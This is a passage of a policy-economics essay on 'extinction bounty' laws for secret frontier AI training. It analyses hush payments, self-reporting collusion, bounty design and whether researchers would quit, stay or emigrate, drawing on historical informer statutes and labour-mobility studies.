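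This backlash came from bus companies facing fines of at most $2,000. AI companies facing fines of $1 million per employee would have far more reason and far more money to lobby against the law. A hunter who spent years gathering evidence would have to trust the legislature not to withdraw the reward in the meantime.

### When rewards backfire

Engstrom asks why reward programmes have rarely spread beyond fraud, despite proposals to use them for workplace safety, pollution and civil rights. In 2014 he found a few exceptions, including rewards for reporting cartels in South Korea, Britain and Hungary.

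Part of his answer is that paying people can weaken their moral reasons for reporting. He cites an experiment by the legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel, who asked people how likely they would be to report different kinds of misconduct. When people did not think the misconduct was very serious, a small reward made them less likely to report it than no reward. They may have taken the offer to mean that reporting was just a way to earn money, and that the offence couldn't be very bad if the government would pay so little.

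A $10 million bounty is unlikely to have that effect, because nobody would take it as a sign that the government thought the offence was trivial. The danger is greater with the small payments that professional hunters might offer to technicians and delivery drivers. Someone who would have called a regulator out of concern for their family might be insulted by an offer of $200.

Engstrom also argues that more reports can mean less deterrence. Suppose an agency has 1,000 days of staff time for investigating tips. It can spend ten days on each tip if it receives 100, but only one day on each if it receives 1,000, and it will then miss more of the guilty. Offenders may therefore be safer even though more people are reporting them. Engstrom considers this plausible but not certain, since the extra tips also include offences the agency would otherwise never have heard about.

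Letting informants sue on their own reduces the agency's workload but gives the government less control over how the law is applied. Private enforcers earn nothing from restraint, so they keep testing how broadly courts will read a vague rule. Under an extinction bounty law, they might sue a university for a borderline experiment, and a few surprising verdicts could extend a ban on frontier training to much of AI research. This is another reason to prefer an offence that is easy to define, such as training without a licence.

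Senior employees usually know more about wrongdoing than junior ones, but they have more to lose, because their skills may be worth little outside the industry. Engstrom suggests that they may care more about anonymity and protection from retaliation than about a larger reward. At a frontier AI company, senior researchers would be best able to prove a violation, but many of them are already wealthy, and only a few other employers could use their skills.

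### Using professional outsiders

Kellerman, who has worked as a consultant inspecting companies that broke financial rules, doubts that insiders alone can expose secret projects, because very few people will risk reporting their employer. He proposes licensing private firms to search financial data for signs of crime. Banks and exchanges would have to share their customers' transaction records. Firms would receive perhaps 30 per cent of any money recovered through their reports, plus a small fee for each detailed report.

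The fee would help professional AI bounty hunters because they could go years without a conviction, and the data would help because they can see little from outside a data centre. A similar law for AI could require companies that rent out chips to share usage records with licensed investigators, who would look for patterns typical of a large training run.

Kellerman criticises the present system, in which governments rely on banks to watch their own customers for money laundering, because the banks have a financial reason not to look too closely. He cites estimates that this system detects less than 1 per cent of the money laundered worldwide. His criticism also applies to insurers. An investigator paid for each conviction would not have this conflict of interest.

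His plan would still be hard to apply to a company that owned its chips and falsified its records. It would also give investigators sensitive information about honest customers, so they would need strict rules on what they could keep and whom they could tell.

### What AI informants can claim today

American law gives some protection to people who report dangerous AI work but offers no reward designed for them. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, which leaves out many of the engineers who would know about a secret training run. The law also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

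The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the federal bill that Gitau and colleagues examined, would protect employees across the country but, like SB 53, would not pay them for reporting. An engineer who won a case under it might recover lost wages, but would be no better off financially than if they had stayed silent. Such protection also does little for someone whom the whole industry refuses to hire.

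Existing rewards might apply in some cases. If a company hid a forbidden project from its investors, an employee could report it to the SEC as securities fraud and claim a share of the penalty if it exceeded $1 million. A company that lied about its safety work to win a government contract might face a suit under the False Claims Act. In both cases, the reward would depend on the money involved in the fraud, not on the danger of the model.

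The closest proposal in Congress to an extinction bounty is the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025. It would reward people who report the smuggling of advanced AI chips. As under the SEC's programme, informants would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected. Smuggling is much easier to prove than a forbidden training run, because investigators can check whether an export licence exists, and chips leave a trail of invoices and shipping documents.

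Rewards for reporting chips also suit a world in which AI does much of the research. A company might then train a dangerous model with only a handful of engineers, but it would still have to obtain the chips. Brokers, warehouse workers and drivers would handle them, and most of those people would have no particular loyalty to the project and no career in AI to lose.

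## Hush payments, self-reporting and other ways to defeat the scheme

People whom an informant's evidence could convict have a reason to pay the informant to withhold it. Extinction Bounties gives the example of a bounty hunter who discovers that a laboratory is secretly training a dangerous AI model. A conviction would cost the laboratory $50 million, of which the hunter would receive $10 million. The laboratory offers the hunter $15 million to say nothing.

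Suppose the fine (F) is $50 million, the bounty (B) is $10 million, and the laboratory offers the hunter a hush payment of $15 million. Both sides prefer this to a trial, because the hunter makes an extra $5 million and the laboratory saves $35 million. Any payment between $10 million and $50 million would leave both better off, so they have F − B, or $40 million, to share. If they split that equally, the hunter gets $30 million in total, three times the bounty.

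Weak evidence reduces the hush payment but doesn't remove the incentive to agree on one. If the chance of conviction were only 80 per cent, the hunter could expect $8 million from a trial and the laboratory could expect to lose $40 million, so both would still be better off with a payment of $15 million.

A hush payment still punishes the offender, but a laboratory that expects to settle for $15 million faces less than a third of the intended fine. A payment made during a training run also lets the run continue, whereas one made after a burglary conceals harm that has already happened.

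### Obstacles to buying silence

Hanson points out in *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* that these deals are risky for the offender. Another hunter may find the same evidence, or buy it from the first one. The hunter may have no evidence and be recording the conversation to get some. A hunter who has taken money once can also come back for more, so the offender has to spread the payments over time. Hanson expects hunters to get much less than the full fine on average.

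Hush payments are less reliable when the evidence is digital, because the laboratory can never be sure that the hunter has deleted every copy. Rewards also encourage people to keep copies. In *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels*, Aubert, Rey and Kovacic (2005) argue that paying informants gives members of price-fixing cartels a reason to gather and store evidence that they might otherwise destroy.

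An employer, however, can easily spread payments over time without ever mentioning a deal, by giving an engineer shares that she will lose if she leaves within five years. If those shares are worth $15 million, she has a strong reason to stay quiet.

Hanson would ban hush payments if the fine is more than about three times the bounty, and would also ban most contact between hunters and insurers, because an insurer that has to pay the fine has the same reason as the offender to buy a hunter's silence. In the website's example, the fine is five times the bounty, so both bans would apply.

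The ban on contact would undermine another part of the Extinction Bounties proposal, in which insurers use tips to decide whom to cover and how much to charge. The 2023 LessWrong post *Fine-insured bounties as AI deterrent* describes a scenario in which someone collects data on chip use and sells it to both insurers and bounty hunters. Insurers who can't buy such information will find it harder to spot dangerous clients.

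Extinction Bounties uses a story about the farming start-up Ecovault to introduce insurers as private regulators, but the story also shows why Hanson is worried. In it, an insurer buys documents from a tipster and keeps them locked in its vault. When Dana Lee asks why the firm hasn't made them public, the underwriter replies that it doesn't have enough proof and that bounty hunting is hard work. After Ecovault goes bankrupt, he and the insurer's chief executive are rumoured to have sold the evidence back to the founder for much more than they paid, in what looks like a hush payment.

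Hanson worries less about amateurs who stumble on evidence and sell their silence, because they spend little on hunting for it and so their deals waste few resources. This makes sense for ordinary crime, but an engineer inside a secret AI project is an amateur in his sense, and she may be the only person able to expose it.

A law from the reign of Elizabeth I barred informers from taking hush money from an offender without a court's consent. It is reprinted in Maryland State Archives' *Alexander's British statutes in force in Maryland* (1912). According to a summary in the Maryland State Archives, an informer who broke this rule had to stand in the pillory for two hours, forfeit £10 and give up informing.

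The ban did not end the practice. *Popular Enforcement of Controversial Legislation* (Beck, 2022) describes informers extorting money for their silence about 160 years later, under the Gin Act of 1736. No one involved in a hush payment has a reason to complain, so the authorities rarely hear about it.

Lawmakers could instead discourage hush payments by letting a hunter keep the payment and still claim the bounty. A laboratory that paid $15 million upfront would then have no protection against being reported. It could pay in instalments, but the hunter would have less to lose by reporting as the remaining payments shrank. But this rule would also make it more profitable to threaten innocent people.

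### How many people the offender has to pay

Silence becomes more expensive when several people hold the evidence. Suppose six engineers can each prove the case against the laboratory. If the other five stay quiet, any one of them could report and collect $10 million, so each needs at least that much to keep the secret. Paying all six would cost $60 million, which is more than the fine. In general, silence fails when

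n · B > F,

where n is the number of people who hold the evidence. Dividing by B shows that n has to exceed F/B, which is 1 divided by the payout share. At a payout share of 20 per cent, silence fails with more than five people. At 50 per cent, it fails with more than two.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to expose large projects, but it assumes the laboratory has nothing to lose except the fine. If a conviction would also end a project worth $200 million, the laboratory would pay up to $250 million for silence, enough to give 25 engineers $10 million each.

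The engineers may also accept less than the bounty, because reporting an employer is costly. Stephan (2014), in *Is the Korean Innovation of Individual Informant Rewards a Viable Cartel Detection*, says that a reward may have to be as large as a lottery win before reporting is worthwhile. Let V be the value of the project to the laboratory and C the cost of reporting to each engineer. Silence then fails only when

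n · (B − C) > F + V.

If each engineer would lose $4 million in future earnings by reporting, a payment of $6 million is enough to keep her quiet, and the laboratory could afford to pay 41 people. If the bounty were $25 million, the laboratory could afford to pay only 11.

A company could also reduce n by telling fewer people what they are working on. Aubert and colleagues list this as a possible side effect of rewards, along with a reluctance to let staff come and go. Both would help keep a training run secret. Turnover is a risk because an engineer who leaves still knows about the run, and the company can no longer use her salary to keep her loyal.

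### When a team reports itself

Raising the bounty until it equals the fine removes the gap that lets both sides gain from a hush payment, but it also lets violators recover their fines by reporting themselves. Suppose ten people work on a forbidden model and each faces a $1 million fine. One of them reports the whole team, including herself. The team pays $10 million in fines, she collects $10 million in bounties, and she gives everyone their money back, so the group loses only its legal costs.

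The team could report itself every day. Extinction Bounties suggests daily fines of $1 million per person, so the team's ten members would owe $820 million over 82 days, but they would also earn $820 million for reporting themselves.

Insurance could make this profitable. If the team had the 90 per cent cover from the littering story, insurers would pay $9 million of the first $10 million in fines and the team would pay $1 million. The team's informant would still collect $10 million, leaving a profit of $9 million before legal costs. If the insurers could recover their money from guilty clients, the team would break even before legal costs.

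The website calls the possibility of paying oneself "a feature, not a bug". In its story, the drug dealer and his runners report themselves because they will get their own fines back and their convictions will protect them from anyone else's claim. This argument has some merit, because an engineer who took part in a forbidden run might never report it if she would have to pay a $1 million fine.

Extinction Bounties' *What About Turning Yourself In?* argues that turning yourself in works only once, because a conviction raises your insurance premiums and makes employers in the industry avoid you. Those consequences would matter much less to a team with wealthy backers that needed to finish only one model than to someone who wanted a normal career afterwards.

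Self-reporting reveals the project to the authorities, a drawback the team can't share out among its members. If the court can halt the training run as well as impose a fine, a team that reports itself partway through loses its work. It would do better to wait until the model is finished, hide a copy and then report itself before anyone else can.

English offenders used a similar trick in the fifteenth century. According to a statute from the reign of Henry VII, in the Maryland State Archives, they arranged for a friendly informer to sue them. They lost on purpose, by confessing or going through a sham trial, and then used the judgment to block any genuine informer who sued over the same offence.

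Parliament responded by letting the genuine informer prove the collusion and continue as if the first case had never happened. Offenders caught colluding faced two years in prison. Under the text in the Maryland State Archives, a private promise not to sue could also no longer stop a case. An extinction bounty law could copy the main rule, so that a hunter who exposed a sham report would win a second full fine from the offenders. Professional hunters would then have a reason to examine every suspicious confession.

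Hanson would pay no bounty when offenders turn themselves in, although he would reduce their fine if they did so quickly. Withholding the bounty would stop a team from openly reporting itself to collect the money, but the team could still give its evidence to a friend who posed as an independent bounty hunter. The rule would also deny a reward to an honest engineer who reported a project she had taken part in.

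The economics of price-fixing offers some support for a full payout. Aubert and colleagues describe the economist Giancarlo Spagnolo's finding that, if the maximum fine is high enough, an authority could deter cartels completely, at no cost to itself, by giving all the fines paid by the other firms to the first one that reports. They also recognise that firms might take turns to report and collect the reward, but consider this unrealistic. Their own model excludes it by assuming that the authority watches an industry closely for ever after the first report.

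Rewards lowered prices in the laboratory experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, but prices would probably have stayed high if the participants had learned to share the rewards and keep the cartel going. Firms in a cartel are rivals with reasons to cheat one another, whereas engineers on a secret project work for the same employer and may believe in what they are building, so they would find it easier to trust a colleague to return their money.

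### Choosing the gap between fine and bounty

Lawmakers can't prevent both self-reporting and hush payments by adjusting the bounty. A team that reports itself loses the fine minus the bounty (F − B) on each conviction, plus its legal costs. When an offender pays an informant for silence, the offender avoids the fine and the informant gives up the bounty, so they have the same F − B to share. A larger gap therefore makes self-reporting more expensive and hush payments more attractive.

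The table shows the trade-off for a $50 million fine on a whole laboratory. It leaves out legal costs, the value of the project and what an engineer would lose by reporting.

| Payout share | Bounty | Cost of self-reporting and gain from silence | Silence fails with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50 million | $0 | 2 or more people |
| 50% | $25 million | $25 million | 3 or more people |
| 20% | $10 million | $40 million | 6 or more people |
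| 10% | $5 million | $45 million | 11 or more people |

Under Polinsky's analysis of private enforcement, the bounty sometimes needs to be larger than the fine. That would be even worse, because a team could make money by reporting itself.

In an early post, *Expand Bounty Hunting*, Hanson wrote that keeping the bounty close to the fine "avoids many problems", though he noted that a higher fine and a lower bounty would deter crime more cheaply. By 2019 he wanted a large gap between the two, because he thought the fine should cover the harm as well as the cost of hunting.

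For secret AI projects, a payout share of around half looks better than either extreme. A team that reported itself would still lose $25 million, and a laboratory would struggle to buy the silence of more than a few people unless the project was very valuable. Lawmakers could also pay participants a smaller share than outsiders. The team could still have a friend claim the outsider's reward on its behalf, but the friend would be committing fraud and would know enough to blackmail the team.

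### Keeping the size of the bounty secret

Another approach is to make it hard for an offender to know how large a bribe to offer. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2016) models an inspector who can report a factory for dumping waste or accept a bribe to destroy the evidence. An inspector who files a false report is caught with probability q and loses their wage, w, so they accept any bribe larger than q · w.

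Suppose dumping is worth $1 million to the factory and the authorities discover 20 per cent of false reports. The authorities would have to pay the inspector a fixed wage of $5 million to make a bribe too expensive for the factory. Ortner and Chassang find that varying the wage at random, and telling only the inspector the amount, can cut this cost by more than half in plausible cases. The factory then doesn't know how large a bribe the inspector would accept, so it must either risk being reported or offer enough to tempt any inspector, which is usually more than it needs to pay.

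The same idea could work for bounties. If the fine is $50 million and everyone knows the bounty is $25 million, the laboratory can offer the hunter slightly more than $25 million, and the hunter will accept. Suppose instead that the bounty is equally likely to be $10 million or $40 million, and only the hunter knows which. An offer just above $10 million succeeds half the time and leads to a $50 million fine the other half, so it costs the laboratory about $30 million on average. An offer just above $40 million always succeeds but costs more. The laboratory will therefore make the low offer, and half the hunters will go to court.

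A hunter with a $40 million bounty would want to prove the amount to the laboratory, so officials must not give hunters any evidence of it that they could show. Random amounts can also backfire. Ortner and Chassang find that random amounts don't always help if inspectors already differ in ways the factory can't see, such as how much they dislike taking bribes.

The method suits professional bounty hunters, because officials could register them and tell them their figures in advance. It is less useful for an engineer who has never thought about claiming a bounty. She would have to contact the authorities to learn her figure, and by then she would probably have decided to report.

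### Waiting for the crime, or causing it

Even a hunter who takes no money from the offender can increase the danger by waiting to report. An engineer might learn in March that her company plans to start a forbidden run in June. She earns nothing by preventing it, but if she waits until the run begins, she can claim $10 million. Hanson acknowledges this problem, and his ban on contact with insurers would make it worse, because a hunter could no longer sell the insurer a warning. He expects insurers to notice most planned crimes themselves.

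*Expand Bounty Hunting* also proposes raising the bounty slowly with the time since the crime, so that easy cases pay little and hard ones pay more. But, as with paying hunters a share of daily fines, an engineer who alone holds the evidence can earn more by waiting to report it.

Lawmakers could reduce this problem by making preparation an offence. If a company needed a licence before it assembled enough chips for a large run, the engineer could collect her reward in March. A smaller payment for information that prevented a run would also help.

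Extinction Bounties describes a mole, a bounty hunter who joins a dangerous project from the start to expose it later. The mole would have to do useful work to win the team's trust, and so would help build the model. The website admits that it would be hard to tell a mole from an opportunist who changed sides when the project was about to be discovered. Unlike an undercover police officer, a mole would have no superior who could end the operation, and would expose the project when the reward was largest.

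In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, Hanson warns that a large difference between the fine and the bounty can tempt hunters, or governments that keep the fines, to create offences. For example, a hunter could offer a small group of engineers $4 million of computing time, encourage them to exceed the legal limit and then claim $10 million for reporting them. The law should deny the bounty to anyone who financed or encouraged the offence and fine them as an offender, which would give other hunters a reason to expose them.

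Beck finds that informers under the Gin Act encouraged people to break the law and made false accusations. Beck also warns that informers tend to pursue technical violations that have little to do with a law's purpose. This is a weakness of the licensing approach, because a university that forgot to renew its licence would be much easier to catch than a company hiding a dangerous run. The bounty for a harmless lapse should therefore be very small.

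Informants might find it easier to invent evidence in AI cases than in gin cases. Training records are computer files, and an insider could alter them or secretly start a forbidden run on the company's chips and then blame the managers. Courts would need to compare the files with records that the informant didn't control, such as electricity use or invoices from a data centre.

An innocent company might also pay a hunter not to report it. In an online appendix, Ortner and Chassang (2017) consider an inspector who threatens to file a false report. If the resulting case would cost an innocent company $2 million, the company will pay up to that much to avoid it. This is unfair, and it also weakens deterrence, because people gain less from obeying the law if they have to pay either way.

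Animal bounties have produced similar frauds. RSPCA Australia's *Should bounties be used in wild animal management programs?* reports that people claimed rewards for foxes killed outside the target area, or stored body parts to present later. Some used animals killed on the roads, and there were reports of thefts from collection depots and from other hunters. *Bounties, Grants, and Market-Making Entrepreneurship* finds that badly designed incentives also had perverse results in the recovery of soldiers' remains in Southeast Asia.

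Animal bounties pay for an object, such as a dead fox, that is meant to show that someone has done something useful. An extinction bounty would pay for a conviction, which is harder to fake. But a bounty hunter could still present old records from a legal training run as evidence of a new offence, so investigators would have to check when the run took place.

In 1951, Parliament abolished the English practice of paying informers to sue. Beck's *The False Claims Act and the English Eradication* attributes this to a conflict between the informer's interest in money and the public's interest in the case. Beck would keep such lawsuits under the American False Claims Act but give public prosecutors a larger role. Stephan, writing about rewards for exposing cartels in South Korea, also thinks the dangers are manageable.

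A public prosecutor could reject a sham report or refuse to pay a hunter who had waited too long. But the prosecutor could also ignore a good case, which is one reason Hanson wants hunters to go to court themselves. One compromise would let hunters sue without permission but require a public official to investigate how they obtained their evidence before they could collect the bounty.

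## Whether researchers would quit, stay or move

Even if bounty hunters and courts did their part, the scheme would prevent nothing if researchers kept doing the work. Extinction Bounties describes its goal as making "dangerous researchers switch jobs", and it expects this to be fairly easy. Training a frontier model takes years of study and a series of deliberate career choices, so the site calls the offence the opposite of a crime of passion. Anyone able to commit it could also live well doing something else.

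A researcher can escape the fine by changing occupation or by moving to another country and doing the same work there. Economists would measure each response with an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of researchers for a 1 per cent change in pay after expected fines. If that pay falls by 10 per cent and 5 per cent of researchers take up other work, the elasticity for changing occupation is 0.5. If another 1 per cent go abroad to carry on, the elasticity for changing country is 0.1. The law works best when many researchers are willing to change occupation and few are willing to emigrate.

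### What it takes to make someone quit

If only money mattered, a researcher would stay in covered work as long as

W − E > W₀,

where W is her yearly pay at a frontier company, E is what she expects to pay in fines herself each year, and W₀ is what she could earn elsewhere. Fines that her insurer pays don't count towards E, but her premium does.

Suppose a researcher earns $2 million a year and could earn $400,000 in a job the law allows. If she expects one $1 million fine a year, she stays, because she still keeps $600,000 more than she would earn elsewhere. If she expects two, she leaves, because she would have nothing left. She earns more by leaving once she expects fines of more than $1.6 million a year. If courts fined her $1 million a day, her fines would exceed that amount on the second day.

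Income tax lowers the total fines needed to make her leave, assuming she can't deduct them from her taxable income. At a tax rate of 40 per cent, she would take home $1.2 million from the frontier company or $240,000 from the other job. The difference is $960,000, so one $1 million fine a year would be just enough.

A much smaller expected fine would be enough to make less well-paid staff leave. An engineer who earns $500,000 and could earn $400,000 elsewhere gains only $100,000 a year before tax from frontier work, and a 10 per cent chance of a $1 million fine cancels that. Since work on existing models would stay legal, the engineer could also move to a different team at the same company.

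### When the employer pays

A company can undo this by promising to pay its employees' fines. E then falls to zero, and the researcher on $2 million has no financial reason to leave. Lawmakers could ban such promises, but the company could give her a raise instead, and it would be hard to prove in court what the raise was for.

What limits the company is how much her work is worth to it. Call this R. If R is $5 million a year and she could earn $400,000 elsewhere, she and the company are jointly $4.6 million a year better off if she stays. They can find a salary that suits them both unless the expected fines are larger than that. She therefore stays as long as

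R − E > W₀,

where E now includes fines on the company for her work. Her current pay has dropped out of the condition, because the company can raise it.

For the most sought-after people, R is very large. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years. That is $62.5 million a year, which would cover a $1 million fine every week and leave more than $10 million. A $1 million fine every day would use up the whole four-year package in 250 days.

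A company that covered $1 million fines for its 1,000 researchers would pay $1 billion a year if courts fined each of them once, and $365 billion if courts fined them daily. Sanders and Schneier put the combined AI spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $380 billion in 2025. Companies of this size could treat one fine per person per year as a cost of doing business, but not daily fines. How often courts can fine people therefore matters more than whether the fine is $1 million or $2 million.

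An employer's promise to cover an engineer's fine is also less reliable once the work is illegal. A company that loses its first case may lose its investors and customers too, so the engineer would have to consider whether it will still exist when her fine is due.

### Ideals and prestige

Some people would do frontier work for less than they could earn elsewhere. If the researcher in the example values the work itself at $1 million a year, perhaps because she thinks it will cure diseases, her turning point rises from $1.6 million to $2.6 million. Extinction Bounties accepts that some people sincerely regard creating AI as a moral duty, even at humanity's expense. A fine might never change what such a person wants to do. It could still bankrupt them, leaving them unable to buy chips or pay staff unless a wealthy backer covered those expenses.

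Researchers' desire for prestige would probably help the law work. Sanders and Schneier cite research showing that scientists accept salaries about 20 per cent lower for industry jobs that let them publish than for similar jobs that don't. On a $2 million salary, that is $400,000 a year. Someone working on an illegal model couldn't publish the results, speak about them at conferences or put them on a CV. A ban would take these rewards away even from people who never got caught, although they could get them back by moving to a country where the work was legal.

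### How readily AI researchers change jobs

The best data on AI researchers' careers come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which linked published papers to US Census Bureau employment records to follow 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. In 2015 dollars, pay at the top 1 per cent level rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry, but only from $301,000 to $392,000 at universities. The example of a researcher who earns $2 million and whose alternative pays $400,000 is therefore realistic, but only near the very top of the pay scale.

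Most of the 42,000 earned far less. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged about $158,000 in industry and $93,000 at universities, and women averaged $113,000 and $77,000. A typical man would therefore lose $65,000 a year by moving to a university, so a 6.5 per cent yearly chance of a $1 million fine would be enough to make him move. Staff at frontier companies probably have more to lose, since the averages cover every kind of AI employer and leave out unexercised stock options.

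As industry pay rose relative to university pay, more researchers left universities for industry. The share leaving each year rose from 2.2 to 3.4 per cent during the 2010s and early 2020s, and from about 4.4 to 6.6 per cent among those under 40. Those who left went on to earn 63 per cent more than similar academics who had moved to another university. They also published about 65 per cent fewer papers a year. Many therefore gave up much public recognition, at least partly for money.

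But even when top industry pay was five times top university pay, about 97 per cent of academics stayed in academia each year. At that rate, roughly 29 per cent would leave over a decade if nobody came back, which is too slow for a law meant to stop the next training run.

Researchers would probably respond faster to a fine than to a job offer, because an academic who turns down a job in industry keeps the life she has, while a researcher who ignores repeated fines loses her savings and her home. The study can't show how much of the movement was due to pay, because companies also offered more computing power and a chance to work with famous colleagues. It suggests that AI researchers respond to money but gives no elasticity that lawmakers could use to set a fine.

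### When researchers emigrate

Imagine one country has 6,000 of the world's 10,000 frontier researchers, and its law makes all of them stop working there. Half quit the field and half emigrate to carry on. The world then has 7,000 frontier researchers, a fall of 30 per cent. But the number working in other countries has risen by 75 per cent, from 4,000 to 7,000. The table shows how these figures change with the share who emigrate.

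| Share who emigrate | Change in researchers worldwide | Change in researchers abroad |
|---|---|---|
| None | −60% | 0% |
| 10% | −54% | +15% |
| 50% | −30% | +75% |
| 100% | 0% | +150% |

Whether the world is safer depends on how dangerous the work is in the countries that receive the emigrants. Let *m* be the share who emigrate and *r* the danger of one researcher's work abroad, compared with the same person's work at home. Before the law, the total danger is 6,000 + 4,000*r*. Afterwards it is (4,000 + 6,000*m*) · *r*. The law makes things worse if

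*r* > 1/*m*.

If half the researchers emigrate, the law backfires when work abroad is more than twice as dangerous as work at home. If only one in ten emigrates, it backfires when work abroad is more than ten times as dangerous. The country's share of the world's researchers doesn't change these thresholds, but it does affect how much good or harm the law does.

The condition makes the simplifying assumption that danger rises in proportion to the number of researchers. A few emigrants who know how the leading models work could speed up a foreign laboratory disproportionately, and that laboratory might take fewer precautions. But emigrants might achieve less in a country with fewer advanced chips. A treaty that closed the safe havens would reduce *m*.

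### Where AI researchers work, and how often they move

By the best available count, 41 per cent of the world's AI researchers work in China and 34 per cent in the United States, so no country has 60 per cent. The count comes from Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, which looked at more than 10,000 people who had papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2022 the United States led with 46 per cent to China's 27.

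If frontier researchers were spread in the same way, an American law would reach about a third of them. If half of those moved abroad to continue and the rest stopped, the number worldwide would fall by only 17 per cent. But most people who present papers at NeurIPS don't train frontier models, and much frontier work never appears in a paper. The American share of the work that a law would forbid is probably higher than 34 per cent.

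Researchers already in the United States have tended to stay. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who had worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. Those who stayed did so through visa delays, pandemic travel bans and official suspicion of Chinese scientists.

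This suggests that *m* could be low. A major qualification is that all 100 could legally do frontier research in America throughout those six years, so none had to choose between their work and their home.

The ten who went to China also show how much a few emigrants can matter. Two founded start-ups and two took senior jobs at large technology companies. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Moonshot's Kimi models are now among the strongest that anyone can download.

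More senior people may now be following them. Recruiters counted over 30 high-level researchers who moved from the United States to China in one year, up from fewer than ten the year before, according to InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026). The Greek news site adds that top researchers' pay now goes further in China than in Silicon Valley, after tax and living costs. An American researcher who moved there to continue frontier work might therefore not be worse off financially.

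Moves to China are still selective. CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*, based on interviews with founders, recruiters and researchers, finds that the flow from China to America has not simply reversed. One founder, Will Wang, left Apple for China in 2018 because he wanted to build hardware and the engineers and suppliers were there. He said that to lead in AI he would have needed to be in Silicon Valley. An American ban on frontier training would remove that reason for AI researchers to stay.

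Fewer researchers may also be arriving in the United States. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that the country's net gain of AI authors and inventors fell from a peak of about 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025, measured as a 12-month average. These figures leave out China, so they miss the flow that would matter most. Stanford HAI also describes them as an 89 per cent drop since 2017 in people moving to America, but the chart shows arrivals minus departures, so some of the drop could be due to people leaving.

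Governments can push these numbers in either direction. The Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, while China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers them generous grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The results have been modest so far. Carnegie Endowment finds that there are still about 30 researchers of Chinese origin in America for every researcher of American origin in China. China has also made it harder for some of its people to leave. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) describes rules that let Beijing bar citizens from going abroad for months or years if they break export controls in ways that threaten national security in industry or technology.

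### What taxes reveal about moving

Nobody has fined researchers for frontier AI work, but many countries have changed the taxes highly paid scientists owe. Like an expected fine, a tax lowers what a person keeps from working in a particular place.

Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2016), in *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, used patent records to see where inventors lived. They focused on "superstars", the top 1 per cent by number of patents and how often later patents cited them. Nearly all superstars pay the top rate of income tax, while slightly less successful inventors often don't. Comparing the two groups in the same country and year let them separate the effect of the top tax rate from everything else happening there.

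If the share of income that superstars kept after tax fell by 10 per cent, the number working in their home country would fall by about 0.3 per cent (an elasticity of about 0.03). The number of foreign superstars would fall by about 10 per cent (an elasticity of about 1).

This matters for AI because many researchers in America come from abroad. In the Census data, 45 per cent of AI researchers in American industry between 2011 and 2021 were born in the United States, 19 per cent in China and 10 per cent in India. If 6,000 frontier researchers had the same mix, 2,700 would be American-born and 3,300 foreign-born. A 10 per cent cut in what they kept of their earnings would lead about eight of the American-born and 330 of the foreign-born researchers to leave the country, or nearly 6 per cent of the total.

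Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva also found that inventors were less sensitive to a country's taxes if their company did much of its research there, and more sensitive if they worked for a multinational. America's frontier AI companies do a lot of their research at home, which would help keep researchers in the country if the government only raised their taxes. But a ban would force the companies to stop that research or move it abroad, and a company with laboratories in several countries could transfer a whole team.

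Moving within a country is easier than moving abroad. *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (Moretti and Wilson, 2017) tracked American scientists in the top 5 per cent for number of patents between 1976 and 2010. When after-tax income in one state rose by 1 per cent compared with another, the net flow of these scientists towards it eventually rose by 1.8 per cent. Since few people move each year, the number living in the state grew by only about 0.4 per cent a year. New York's 2006 cut in its top income tax rate, from 7.5 to 6.85 per cent, brought in roughly three more of these scientists a year.

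Moving to another state doesn't require a visa or a new language, so researchers' response to a national law should be weaker than their response to state taxes. State taxes are a much closer comparison for a law passed by a single state, such as the Arkansas fine in the 2023 LessWrong post. Moretti and Wilson also found that university scientists didn't respond to personal taxes, perhaps because colleagues and academic prestige mattered more to them.

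Neither study can predict what a large fine would do. Tax changes usually take a few per cent of a person's income, while repeated fines could take all of it. An elasticity measured on small changes may be badly wrong for large ones. An inventor also has to leave the country or state to avoid its income tax, whereas a researcher can avoid an extinction bounty by changing jobs at home. Many researchers who would have emigrated to escape a tax of the same size would therefore change jobs instead. Those who refused to change jobs would have a much stronger reason to emigrate than any of the inventors had.

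### Stem-cell scientists after 2001

The United States has tried to discourage a single area of research before. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for work on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Many scientists predicted a brain drain, and a few well-known researchers did leave the country, but a few cases can't show how common leaving was.

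Bush's stem cell policy resembled an extinction bounty more closely than a tax does, because it targeted what scientists studied. But it only withheld federal money. Scientists could legally continue with private funds, and in 2004 Californians voted to provide $3 billion of state money. A ban on frontier training would apply regardless of who funded the work, which would give committed researchers more reason to emigrate.

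Besides quitting, staying or moving, researchers could also work with foreign partners from home. An AI researcher could remain in America, stop training models there and advise a foreign laboratory over video calls. In America, she would be counted as having quit. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the law covers helping with a training run abroad.

### Who would remain

Fines would first drive out the engineers who gain least from frontier work. The top engineers would leave last because their employers would pay the most to keep them. If the best-paid tenth of a team did half of its useful work, the company could lose everyone else and still keep half its output.

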